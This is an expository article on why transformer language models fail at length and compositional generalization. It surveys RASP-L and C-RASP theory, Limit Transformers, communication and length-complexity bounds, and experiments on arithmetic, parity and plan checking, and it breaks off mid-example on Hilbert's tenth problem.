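# Length and compositional generalization failures in transformer language models

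## What it means to handle longer inputs and new combinations

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models, can reach almost perfect accuracy on inputs like those in their training data and then fail on inputs that a person would regard as more of the same. They can fail at length generalization, such as solving a sum with one more digit, or at compositional generalization, such as applying two familiar operations in an unfamiliar order. Both failures arise because many different rules fit any finite set of examples but give different answers on other inputs. It is difficult to determine which rule a network has learned and what that rule does on inputs outside the training data.

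### How a transformer processes a sequence

The model receives text as tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters. It stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in its vocabulary. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in a sequence, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't specify addition or any other rule. If the text contains "12+35=47", training makes the model more likely to predict 4 and then 7, whatever computation produces those predictions.

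That computation runs through a stack of layers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built each half of the original transformer, a translation system, from six of them. The core of a layer is attention, which moves information between tokens. Every token's vector yields a query, a key and a value. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, glosses the query as the context a token needs, the key as the context it offers, and the value as the content it passes along. To update token i, the layer multiplies i's query with the key of every token j and turns the results into weights:

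weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The weights for token i add up to one, and token i receives the weighted average of all the values. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, and the next layer begins.

Language models add a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, the model could see the next token it should predict.

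Queries and keys computed only from a token's content contain no information about word order, so without a mask, the vector for "dog" would be the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". For the original transformer, Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. They used sine and cosine functions of the token's index, partly because they thought these might let a model extrapolate to sequences longer than those in training. Many later encodings mark the distance between tokens instead.

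Language models may not need an explicit position signal. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal models with no position encoding (a setup now known as NoPE) and found them competitive with standard ones. The models still learned position information. The researchers conjecture that the causal mask supplies it, since the model can infer a token's position from how many tokens precede it. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explicitly contrasts this with unmasked attention, which provides no such clue.

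One pass through the layers performs a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is. A model can get more steps by writing intermediate results as tokens and reading them back, which researchers call a scratchpad, or chain of thought. A direct model is trained to give only the final answer, while a step-by-step model is trained to write the intermediate results first. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), the detailed scratchpad for a three-digit sum lists the digits of both numbers, shows the addition and carry for one column per line, and then gives the total. It takes 281 tokens on average, compared with 13 for the sum written without a scratchpad.

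### Inside and outside the training support

The usual test of a trained model uses held-out examples drawn from the same source as the training data. High held-out accuracy shows that the model has done more than memorize, but not how it will handle inputs that the source never produces. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) treats these two questions separately, with the number of training examples governing how reliably the data identify the target within the familiar range, and their length governing how far the result extends beyond it.

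In *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, Ahuja and Mansouri (2024) define both kinds of generalization in terms of the training support, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. A model trained on sequences of length at most T achieves length generalization if it makes zero error at every length. For compositional generalization, they keep the length fixed and allow any combination of tokens, provided that each token appeared at the same position in training.

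Their example is multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The training pairs come only from a diamond in the middle of the unit square, where |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| ≤ ½, while the test pairs come from the whole square. Training includes pairs with 0.9 as the first number and pairs with 0.9 as the second, but not (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the diamond. A model could multiply every pair in the diamond perfectly and still get pairs in the corners of the square wrong.

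Zero error at every length is a standard used in proofs. In experimental papers, "length generalization" means high accuracy at a few chosen lengths beyond the training range. Older work has other names for much the same tests. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) includes a "productivity" test for longer sequences and a "systematicity" test for new combinations.

The parts that combine can also be operations. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained networks on some sequences of string operations and tested them on others. The networks scored 90–100% on new strings when the sequence of operations had appeared in training. Some of the direct models scored zero on unfamiliar sequences, a failure that held-out accuracy did not predict.

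### Rules that agree in training and part outside it

Suppose a network is trained only on sums of numbers with up to three digits. The rule "add every column" fits this data, and so does "add only the last three columns, and write down any carry left over". The two rules give the same answer on every training example, but on 4527 + 1238 the first gives 5765 and the second gives 765.

A million more three-digit sums would not distinguish "add every column" from a rule that works only up to three digits, but a handful of four-digit sums would. Without four-digit examples, the data provide no reason to prefer either rule, so any preference has to come from the architecture and the training procedure. "Add every column" seems obvious to people because they already know what addition is for.

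Real networks can behave less neatly than the example. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* describes a network that learned to add numbers of up to three digits using a detailed scratchpad. Given 8465 + 3541, which is 12006, it copied the numbers into its scratchpad as 846 and 351, dropping the 5 and the 4, and then correctly added these shorter numbers to get 1197. When the experimenters supplied the full lists of digits, it dropped digits one line later and answered 1200. When they supplied every intermediate step, leaving it only the result to copy, it wrote 1206. All three answers have four digits, the most that a sum of two three-digit numbers can have. Neither of the neat rules describes this behaviour. The network mostly got the column arithmetic right but failed to copy longer numbers in full from one line to the next.

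Combinations of operations raise the same problem. Pruthi and colleagues use operations such as *sort*, which puts the letters of a string in alphabetical order, and *shift*, which moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet and turns z into a. Suppose a model is trained on each operation alone and on "sort, then shift", and is tested on "shift, then sort". Only the order is new. On the string "zab", sorting first gives "abz" and then "bca". Shifting first gives "abc", which is already sorted.

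This test is weaker than it seems because the two orders give different results only when the string contains a z. About 79% of random six-letter strings contain no z, so a network that ignored the requested order and always sorted first would still score about 79% on the new combination. Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences composition equivalent if they compute the same overall function. Such overlaps can make a direct model look far more capable than it is.

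Transformers do not always fail on new combinations. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), small transformers were trained on chains of symbolic operators over integers, with one pair of operators held out entirely. They inferred the missing pair, and did so better than any method that predicts new cases from their similarity to training examples.

### Three explanations of a failure

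A network that fails outside its training support may have learned a wrong rule that happens to fit the training data, and the remedy is then different training data or another architecture. If it has learned the right rule but executes it unreliably, the remedy is better accuracy at each step. It may also be unable to represent the right rule for inputs of that size, in which case it needs more layers or a scratchpad.

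The different-rule explanation has direct support. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data, one checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other checking that they nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out data. On strings such as ")(", where the rules give different answers, some networks followed the equal-number rule and others followed the nesting rule.

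If a model executes each step correctly with probability p, independently, and never corrects itself, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, its chance of success falls below one half at step 69, and at p = 0.999, only at step 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution alone by removing the need to plan. They gave pretrained language models a dictionary from words to integers and, at each turn, a word whose value the model had to add to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but when answering directly, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

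That is worse than a constant error rate would suggest. Sinha and colleagues found part of the reason by planting mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's context contained, the more new ones it made. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect and completed far more steps, more than 2,100 in a single turn for GPT-5. Execution errors should therefore show up as a decline in accuracy that begins inside the training range and continues past it, while a wrong rule would more naturally produce a sudden drop at the edge of that range. This is a rough guide, since a wrong rule can also give right answers some of the time.

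Whether a transformer can represent the right rule depends on its depth and the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, start from the result that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve certain sequential tasks at every length. One such task is state tracking, or keeping a value up to date through a sequence of changes. But the same transformer may solve these tasks up to some length, which grows exponentially with the number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that 32 layers are enough for strings of about 100 symbols and 80 layers for strings of 440,000. These figures mean that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

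*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* also describes a network trained on sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers but not two-digit numbers. It failed on both two-digit and four-digit sums. A two-digit sum takes fewer steps than a three-digit one and should need no larger network, so neither unreliable execution nor a limit on representation plausibly explains the two-digit failure. The network had learned something tied to the particular lengths in its training data.

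Henry and colleagues describe length generalization as a sign that a transformer has learned an underlying algorithm rather than heuristics that depend on length. Success is good evidence of such an algorithm, but failure is weaker evidence against one. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, point out that a longer input also contains positions the network never saw in training, so a poor score need not mean that it failed to learn the task. Their experiments keep the input at 256 tokens and vary only the distance between a passage and the place where the network must copy it. A network that fails on unfamiliar positions does compute a different function outside its training support, and in that sense it has learned a different rule. But changing the position encoding may fix the failure, while more varied training data might do little.

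Four kinds of evidence bear on these explanations, and each has limits. Theory can establish what a transformer can represent and which training data would force an ideal learner to adopt the right rule. Much of it describes tasks in C-RASP, a small programming language of counting and comparison. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) assumes a learner that has every example up to some length and fits them all perfectly. Anything impossible for that learner is also impossible in practice, but a guarantee for it may not hold in real training. Controlled experiments train small networks on artificial data, so researchers know the training support exactly and can change one thing at a time, but a three-layer network may behave unlike a large one. Studies of circuits examine the computation itself and could in principle distinguish a wrong rule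 from a right one badly executed, but their results need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues could predict from attention patterns which networks would follow the nesting rule, yet some of the attention heads behind the prediction worked against that rule. Tests of pretrained models examine the systems people use, but the contents of their training sets are largely unknown. As Pruthi and colleagues note, a high score may only mean that the "new" combinations were already in the training data.

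## Theory of which tasks transformers can learn at every length

Small transformers can generalize to sequences longer than those they trained on, but only for some tasks. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained networks to count from one number to another, writing out every number in between. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, the networks counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. The same kind of network did no better than chance at addition only five tokens past its training range, and it also failed at PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Theorists' main proposal for predicting which tasks will generalize is that a transformer succeeds at new lengths when a single short program, built from operations that attention can carry out, solves the task at every length.

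### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues write such programs in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP in 2021 around the operations of a transformer. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. It can transform each token separately, much as a feed-forward network does, or collect information from earlier tokens that meet some condition, much as attention does. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

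RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but would have difficulty learning. A RASP-L program can check which of two positions comes first, or step to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as dividing an index by two. Position vectors that support halving for indices up to 20 won't necessarily support it at 50.

According to the conjecture, a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at all lengths, its solution must correspond to a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on other inputs. The conjecture rests on a guess that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. The variety of the data also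 matters in practice. When Zhou and colleagues trained networks to count using sequences of a single length, the networks did not generalize at all.

They found simple programs for counting, sorting, picking out the most frequent token, and copying a string with no repeated tokens, and their networks generalized to longer inputs on all four tasks. Networks trained to copy repeat-free strings of up to 40 tokens, for instance, copied strings of 50 perfectly. They found no simple programs for addition, PARITY, or copying strings made from only two symbols, and their networks failed to generalize on these tasks.

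Failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists, and RASP-L wasn't defined completely enough to allow such a proof. Whether a program exists may also matter less than the conjecture implies. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large, randomly initialized transformer would tend to mix many computations together, so a task with a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn.

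### From a conjecture to a theorem

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. It covers causal transformers with absolute position encodings, in which every position has its own learned vector, and those with no position encoding (NoPE). With absolute encodings, a network built for 100 tokens has no vector for position 101, and one built for 200 tokens has more parameters, so it is unclear what it would mean for both to use the same algorithm.

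To make this precise, Huang and colleagues define a Limit Transformer, a mathematical object that nobody trains. It accepts inputs of any length, stores its weights with a fixed number of bits, and adds a term to the usual attention score:

score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ + φ(i, j)

The function φ depends only on the two positions. Without restrictions, it could encode different behavior for every input length, so the theorem requires two conditions. The periodic condition requires the position vectors to repeat after a fixed number of positions, for example by marking only whether a position is odd or even. The local condition requires φ to depend only on the distance between two tokens and to be zero beyond some maximum distance. A head can then use position to pick out the previous token, but not the token halfway back to the start, because the distance to that token grows with the input.

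The local condition reflects a limit of training on short inputs. If no training input has more than 50 tokens, no two tokens are 80 places apart, so the data doesn't determine how position should affect attention at that distance.

For each length n, the idealized learner works as follows:

1. It considers every transformer with room for n tokens that uses position in the same way wherever in that space the input starts.
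2. It keeps those that give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens.
3. It picks one whose complexity penalty is within 1/n of the lowest achievable.

The penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, with the size and precision of the weights, and with the strength of attention that comes from position alone. The positional part of the penalty discourages accidental attention between tokens that are farther apart than any in training.

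Suppose a Limit Transformer meeting both conditions computes the task. Huang and colleagues prove that, once n exceeds some threshold N₀, every network the learner picks after fitting inputs of up to n/2 tokens is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens. Conversely, if the learner succeeds in this way and the penalty stays below a fixed bound as n grows, such a Limit Transformer exists.

The proof works by elimination. With a bounded penalty, the learner's networks can implement only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm gives a wrong answer on some string, so the learner discards it once the training inputs reach that string's length. When the training inputs are long enough, only correct algorithms remain.

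This argument depends on limited precision. Take the rule "accept a string if α times the number of ones is at least the number of zeros". The rules with α = 1 and α = 1.001 give the same answer on every string shorter than 2,001 symbols, and first differ on strings with 1,000 ones and 1,001 zeros. Values of α closer to 1 take longer strings to distinguish from 1. With unlimited precision, some wrong rule would therefore match the correct one on every training string, whatever the maximum training length.

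### Programs that count

The easiest way to show that a suitable Limit Transformer exists is to write a program in C-RASP, the language of counting and comparison. Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP. Huang and colleagues added periodic and local relations between positions and proved that every program in the extended language translates into a Limit Transformer that meets both conditions.

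A C-RASP program computes true-or-false values and counts at each position i. It can test which token stands there, count the positions up to i that satisfy some condition, add or subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". The value of the last line at the last position is the answer. The program for MAJORITY, which asks whether a string has at least as many ones as zeros, takes three lines:

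```
ones(i)   = number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 1
zeros(i)  = number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 0
answer(i) = ones(i) ≥ zeros(i)
```

Attention can do this kind of counting because it averages. If a head gives equal weight to all tokens so far, and the value is 1 for each one and 0 for each zero, its output is the share of ones. A second head can compute the share of zeros. Comparing the two shares is equivalent to comparing the counts, for strings of any length.

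A program that checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab" also uses a local relation:

```
prev_a(i)  = number of positions j = i − 1 that hold an a
ends_ab(i) = position i holds a b, and prev_a(i) ≥ 1
count(i)   = number of positions j ≤ i where ends_ab(j) is true
answer(i)  = count(i) ≥ 1
```

On "bbab", ends_ab is true at the fourth position, so the count reaches 1 and the answer is yes. On "bbaa", the count stays at 0, so the answer is no. When a program needs no periodic or local relations, as with MAJORITY, the guarantee holds even for transformers with no positional encoding (NoPE).

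Huang and colleagues prove that C-RASP cannot express PARITY, although the task looks almost as simple as MAJORITY. C-RASP has no operation for testing whether a count is even, and no combination of its permitted operations can replace one. The simplest case is a program with no information about position, run on a string of n ones. For large n, every comparison in the program reduces to an inequality such as 3n + 5 ≥ 2n + 40, whose truth value changes at most once as n grows. The program's answer therefore stops changing beyond some length, while the correct answer keeps alternating.

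Periodic position information solves this special case, since a string of n 1s has an even number of them exactly when its last position is even. The proof removes that help by padding each 1 with s zeros before it and s − 1 zeros after it, where s is a multiple of every period in the program and larger than the reach of its local relations. Every 1 then has the same periodic code and only zeros nearby. Position no longer provides useful information, so a program for PARITY would have to solve the special case without it, which position-free programs cannot do.

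Another simple task without a program is to decide whether the last symbol other than e is b in a string of a's, b's and e's. The letters a and b can stand for writing one of two values into a memory cell, and e for leaving it unchanged. Reading the cell is then a very small case of state tracking. Nested counts can determine some facts about order, such as whether any b comes after an a. They cannot identify the latest write when a's and b's may alternate any number of times, and a local relation doesn't help if a long run of e's follows that write.

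The proof is by contradiction. If a program for the memory cell existed, a few more lines would turn it into a program that detects two b's with only e's between them. At each b, the new program would check whether the cell held b at the previous position, and count the b's where it did. But Andreas Krebs had shown in 2008 that a logic of majority votes, which can express all position-free C-RASP programs, cannot detect this pattern. Huang and colleagues extended the result to periodic and local relations with another padding argument.

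### How much one half of an input can pass to the other

Copying and addition are hard because they require moving too much information from one part of the input to another. To measure this, Huang and colleagues divide an input of 2N tokens between two people, giving Alice the first half and Bob the second. Bob wants to compute everything a Limit Transformer would compute at his positions, some of which attend to Alice's tokens. If the Limit Transformer meets the periodic and local conditions, Alice needs to send him at most about C log N bits, where C depends on the network but not on N.

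Such a short message is enough because the network rounds its attention scores. Alice's tokens therefore fall into a fixed number of groups, and any token of Bob's gives the same score to every member of a group. Tokens near the boundary, where local relations apply, go into groups of their own. Since attention computes a weighted average, Bob needs only the number of members in each group and the sum of their value vectors, which together take a number of bits proportional to log N. Alice sends one such summary for each layer.

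Suppose Alice's half is an arbitrary string of N bits and Bob must reproduce it. There are 2ᴺ possible strings, so her message needs N bits. If C were 100, with logarithms to base 2, the available message would become too short when the string reached a little over 1,000 bits. For a string of a million bits, the message would be limited to about 2,000 bits. Addition and multiplication are at least as hard as copying, because adding zero to a number or multiplying it by one copies it.

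None of this prevents a transformer from copying strings of 1,000 tokens. Suitable weights may exist for each length, but as the length grows, the network needs more layers, more heads, higher precision or larger weights. There is therefore no single algorithm of bounded complexity for training to find that works at every length. This limit is separate from whether a transformer can represent the right answers at a given length. Transformers can in principle represent small state machines, including the one for the memory cell, but Huang and colleagues find that they fail to generalize on some of them.

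*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) concludes that a single head cannot copy strings of every length if it scores tokens by distance and its scores peak at one distance. To copy a string of n tokens, the head must attend about n places back, so the distance it needs grows with the string.

The communication argument cannot exclude PARITY, however, because Alice can tell Bob in one bit whether her half has an even number of ones. The case against PARITY and the memory cell depends only on C-RASP. Huang and colleagues leave open whether Limit Transformers can compute anything C-RASP cannot, so the theory is less conclusive about these tasks than about copying and addition.

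Copying becomes much easier when no token occurs twice. Suppose the string is "k d m" and the network has just written "d" in its copy. It can find the earlier "d" and write the token after it, "m". The circuit that does this, called an induction head, needs two layers. The first records the previous token at each position, and the second attends to the position whose record matches the current token. If "d" occurred twice with different successors, the match would be ambiguous. The first layer relies on a local relation, so the guarantee doesn't extend to NoPE networks.

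### Predictions and trained networks

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions by training networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and measuring accuracy at lengths from 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks:

| Task | Program without position relations | Program with periodic and local relations |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of two symbols | yes | yes |
| Most frequent of 26 symbols | yes | yes |
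| Sorting | yes | yes |
| Three interleaved majorities | none found | yes |
| Copying without repeats | no | yes |
| Copying with repeats | no | no |
| PARITY | no | no |
| Binary addition | no | no |

Networks with absolute encodings generalized on the five tasks with a program in the last column and failed on the other three. For NoPE networks, the middle column predicted success.

The second test used 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. A network got credit for a string only if it predicted the permitted next symbols at every step. Networks with absolute encodings generalized on the 13 and failed on the four, one of which was the memory cell. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, do well on all 17, so the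 failures depend on the architecture as well as the tasks.

Standard measures of difficulty were worse at predicting which tasks transformers generalize on. One such measure, dot-depth, is 12 for a language of brackets nested up to 12 deep and only 2 for the memory cell, yet transformers generalized on the brackets and failed on the memory cell. Circuit complexity also ranked tasks in the wrong order. Addition is in AC⁰, a class of problems that very simple circuits can solve, and MAJORITY is not, but transformers generalized on MAJORITY and failed on addition.

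Huang and colleagues tried different training settings until one performed well at lengths below 100, so inputs beyond the training range influenced the choice of network. This makes the successes slightly less impressive. The failures are more informative because they persisted despite this search. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division on regular languages at greater lengths. Networks trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate at up to 500 on languages with C-RASP programs, while accuracy fell steadily on languages without them. The pattern held across random seeds.

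### Vocabularies that grow with the input

Any string of more than 26 letters from a 26-letter alphabet must repeat a letter. Copying strings without repeats at every length therefore requires an alphabet that grows with the length, but C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with an extension called C\*-RASP, which divides the tokens into a fixed set, such as the names of actions, and an open-ended set, such as numbered objects. For tokens in the open-ended set, a program can check only whether the tokens at two places match or whether their numbers differ by a fixed amount, so it cannot test whether a token is object 7.

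For tasks with a C\*-RASP program, Sarrof and colleagues prove a guarantee like the earlier one. Their learner fits all short inputs that use a limited range of object names, and beyond some threshold it is correct on longer inputs with more names. They suggest that the same approach might explain the benefit of placing a unique marker, or signpost token, beside each input item.

Their main application is checking plans. A plan is a list of actions, each with preconditions and effects. The network must decide whether every action is allowed at its point in the plan and whether the plan reaches its goal. In one set of problems, actions add balls of some colour to a bag or remove all balls of that colour. Starting with an empty bag, "add red, add red, remove red" leaves no red balls, while "add red, remove red, add red" leaves some. Both plans have two additions and one removal, so the network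 can't get the answer from the totals. It has to find the last action that affected red, which is the same problem as the memory-cell task.

If the rules forbid adding a colour that is already in the bag or removing one that is absent, additions and removals of red must alternate. An initially empty bag then contains red exactly when there has been one more addition than removal, so counting is enough to track whether red is present. Sarrof and colleagues call a planning problem well-formed if every listed effect of an action changes something, and they prove that C\*-RASP can check plans for all such problems. It can also check plans in which actions only make facts true. Without these restrictions, some planning problems contain the memory-cell task. If an action's effects may depend on the current situation, some contain PARITY.

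The game Lights Out involves PARITY. Pressing a light on a five-by-five grid toggles it and its neighbours, so whether a light ends up on depends on whether the number of relevant presses is odd or even. Sarrof and colleagues trained networks to check plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. On Lights Out, the networks performed at chance, even though the grid stayed the same size. The researchers then created a separate action for each combination of states that the affected lights could be in, so pressing a corner light became eight different actions. With this version, the networks generalized perfectly. Each action's name now specified which lights had to be on, so the networks no longer needed to work out parity.

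The ball-and-bag networks also behaved as predicted. Their accuracy stayed high under the strict rules but fell with plan length when redundant actions were allowed. Well-formed problems are common. Sarrof and colleagues estimate that 70% of the domains in one track of a 2023 planning competition come with generators that produce only well-formed problems. However, their results apply to checking a finished plan, and they warn that extending them to generating a plan is not straightforward.

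### Answers that depend on only a few tokens

The theorems described so far require the right answer on every string. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a low average error on longer inputs, because transformers can do well on typical inputs and still fail on unusual ones. It proposes that transformers generalize to longer inputs when each predicted token depends on a fixed number k of earlier tokens, regardless of input length.

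In their model of the data, k related tokens determine the answer, and random tokens fill the remaining positions. Their idealized learner is a generalized attention head that scores whole groups of k tokens, where an ordinary head scores tokens singly. They assume that the relevant tokens lie within a fixed distance of one another, that attention depends only on relative position, and that the relevant groups occur throughout the training sequences. Suppose some function in the learner's class has an average error of at most δ at every length. After minimizing its error on lengths from L/2 to L, the learner has an error at a longer length M of at most

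η(L) · η(M) · L · M² · δ

The factors η(L) and η(M) measure how unevenly the relevant groups are spread over positions. In a natural example they equal L and M. If δ is zero, the error at the longer length is also zero. Otherwise the bound is extremely loose. In that example, the bound multiplies δ by about 300 billion when going from length 50 to 500, although Golowich and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible factor.

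Their experiments support the role of k more directly. In one, they trained networks to compute the parity of a few bits in a string, with special markers pointing to the bits that mattered. They trained the networks on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 500. Across several artificial tasks, the networks generalized better when the answer depended on fewer tokens. In ordinary PARITY, by contrast, the answer depends on every bit, so k grows with the length of the input.

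However, generalization doesn't require sparsity. MAJORITY also depends on every token, and transformers generalize well on it. The memory cell shows the difference between the two standards. Its answer depends on one token, which may be arbitrarily far back. In random strings of a, b and e, the last ten symbols are all e in only about one string in 59,000. A network that used only the last ten symbols would therefore have almost no average error, but it would be unreliable on strings ending in ten or more e's.

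Many tasks violate the requirement that relevant tokens lie close together, and Golowich and colleagues show that the theorem fails without it. Position coupling addresses this by giving the same position number to tokens that belong together. In string reversal, for example, each input token shares its number with its copy in the output. Golowich and colleagues prove that a simplified form of this technique removes the distance requirement.

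### Limits of the guarantees

Huang and colleagues' learner fits every possible input up to the training length, which is about two quadrillion strings for two symbols and lengths up to 50. It also finds a network with nearly the lowest penalty among all that fit, whereas real training uses gradient descent from a random start and has no such penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that random initialization has a similar effect in wide networks because it keeps attention based on position alone close to zero. This supports one part of the penalty but does not prove that gradient descent will find the same network as their learner.

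The main theorem also covers only absolute encodings and NoPE, while many large open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates query and key vectors by angles proportional to position. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* describes some relative encodings as easier to include. ALiBi, which lowers attention scores as distance grows, acts much like an extra set of local relations. Periodic relations can describe a version of RoPE, but not its behavior in ordinary use. The guarantees also don't cover models that write out intermediate steps.

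For tasks outside the class, the theory predicts failure less firmly than the experiments might suggest. Huang and colleagues prove that failure occurs for some schedule of training lengths, which may grow much more slowly than the test lengths, but not that a learner fitted up to length n/2 must fail at length n. The theorem therefore does not rule out a network that learns addition from 1,000-token inputs and succeeds at 2,000. Even for tasks inside the class, the theory gives no value for the threshold N₀, and Yang and colleagues have proved that no computable bound on the necessary training length exists for C-RASP as a whole.

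## Theory of how long the training examples must be

The training length that Huang and colleagues' theorem requires might be 20 tokens, or it might be too many tokens to store. Theorists estimate it by asking how long inputs can get before two different rules give different answers.

In a string of a's and b's, an alternation is a place where the letter changes. A string of up to three letters has at most two alternations, so it fails both the rule "at least three alternations" and the rule "at least four alternations". The shortest strings that distinguish the rules are "abab" and "baba", which have exactly three alternations and satisfy only the first rule. In general, the rules for k and k + 1 alternations give the same result on every string of up to k letters and first differ at k + 1 letters.

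### Length complexity

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, call the necessary training length the length complexity. For a finite set of rules, it is the smallest n such that any two different rules in the set disagree on some string of at most n symbols. The set has to be finite because, for any training length, some alternation rules have k so large that they agree on every string up to that length. They therefore limit the size of the rules and study how the length complexity grows with that limit.

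The ideal learner tries rules in order of increasing complexity and returns the first that fits every training string. If it has all strings up to the length complexity, only one rule within the cap fits, so it finds the target. With shorter strings, at least two rules may fit, and any learning method that picks one of them is wrong whenever the other is the target.

For a finite-state machine with c states, strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to identify the machine. PARITY needs only two states, so a learner choosing among two-state machines could identify it from strings of at most two symbols. Transformers fail on PARITY even after training on far longer strings. The training length a task requires therefore depends on which other rules the learner considers.

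Chen and colleagues also show when a computable bound exists. If a formula gave a sufficient training length for every cap, anyone could decide whether two descriptions define the same rule by comparing them on all strings up to that length. No algorithm can decide this for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as those in programming languages, so no such formula exists for them. The length complexity is still finite for every cap, but no computable function bounds it from above.

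For one-layer C-RASP, the counting language of the previous section, Chen and colleagues study programs that accept a string of n bits if

a · (number of ones) − b · n − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers of size at most T. They prove that the length complexity grows no faster than T². Some algebra shows where the square comes from. The program accepts when the number of ones exceeds the threshold (bn + d)/a. If two programs have different ratios b/a, both between 0 and 1, their thresholds are at least (n − 2T²)/T² apart. At n = 3T² the gap is at least 1, so some whole number of ones passes one threshold and not the other. With constants up to 10, strings of 300 bits separate any such pair.

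The two-layer programs that Chen and colleagues study apply K tests of whether the share of ones so far exceeds some fraction, at every position. The second layer then combines the counts of positions that pass each test. For example, one program accepts a string if ones have been in the majority at more than half of its positions. The bound for these programs is T raised to a power proportional to K. The researchers suspect that the necessary length grows at about this rate, but have not proved it.

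### Replacing a long input with a short one

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) derives bounds for Limit Transformers directly. Suppose the outputs of two networks depend only on the share of ones in a string. Each network then gives the same output for a million tokens with 60% ones as for ten tokens with six ones, so if the two networks' outputs match on every ten-token string, they also match on that million-token string.

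For one-layer networks, the main step is showing that only the proportions of the different kinds of token matter. Attention scores in this model grow with the logarithm of the input length, so the highest-scoring tokens increasingly outweigh the rest. With p bits of precision and a gap of at least γ between the highest score and the next, the other weights round to zero once the input reaches 2^(p/γ) tokens. The network then averages equally over the top-scoring tokens, so its output depends only on the proportions. Izzo and colleagues build a short string that nearly preserves these proportions for both networks at once.

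By this argument, if two networks differ by at most ε on all strings up to length N, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on longer strings. The required N is the larger of 2^(p/γ) and a polynomial in the size of the weights, the number of different tokens, the period of the position signal and 1/ε. With p = 16 bits, the exponential term is 65,536 for γ = 1 and about 4.3 billion for γ = 0.5. This term may overestimate the required length, since attention can become this selective at shorter lengths.

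In a two-layer network, the second layer receives mixtures of tokens, so its output can also depend on which tokens are adjacent and how the proportions change along the string. Izzo and colleagues therefore build the short string by keeping randomly chosen blocks of the long one, and prove that some choice of blocks preserves both networks' outputs closely enough. The resulting bound grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

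They also trained small networks on tasks such as averaging the tokens at every p-th position. As the test strings got longer, the error levelled off. This final error was lower after training on longer strings and higher for larger p, which agrees with the direction of the bounds, though the experiments didn't test their exact size.

### Programs that encode equations

Yang and colleagues show that the computable bounds do not extend to all two-layer C-RASP programs. Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of finding a procedure that decides whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists.

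The proof breaks an equation into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z, and uses the number of times a letter occurs as the value of a variable. To check an addition, a program compares the number of x's plus the number of y's with the number of z's. Multiplication needs a pattern. The string for 2 · 3 = 6 is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

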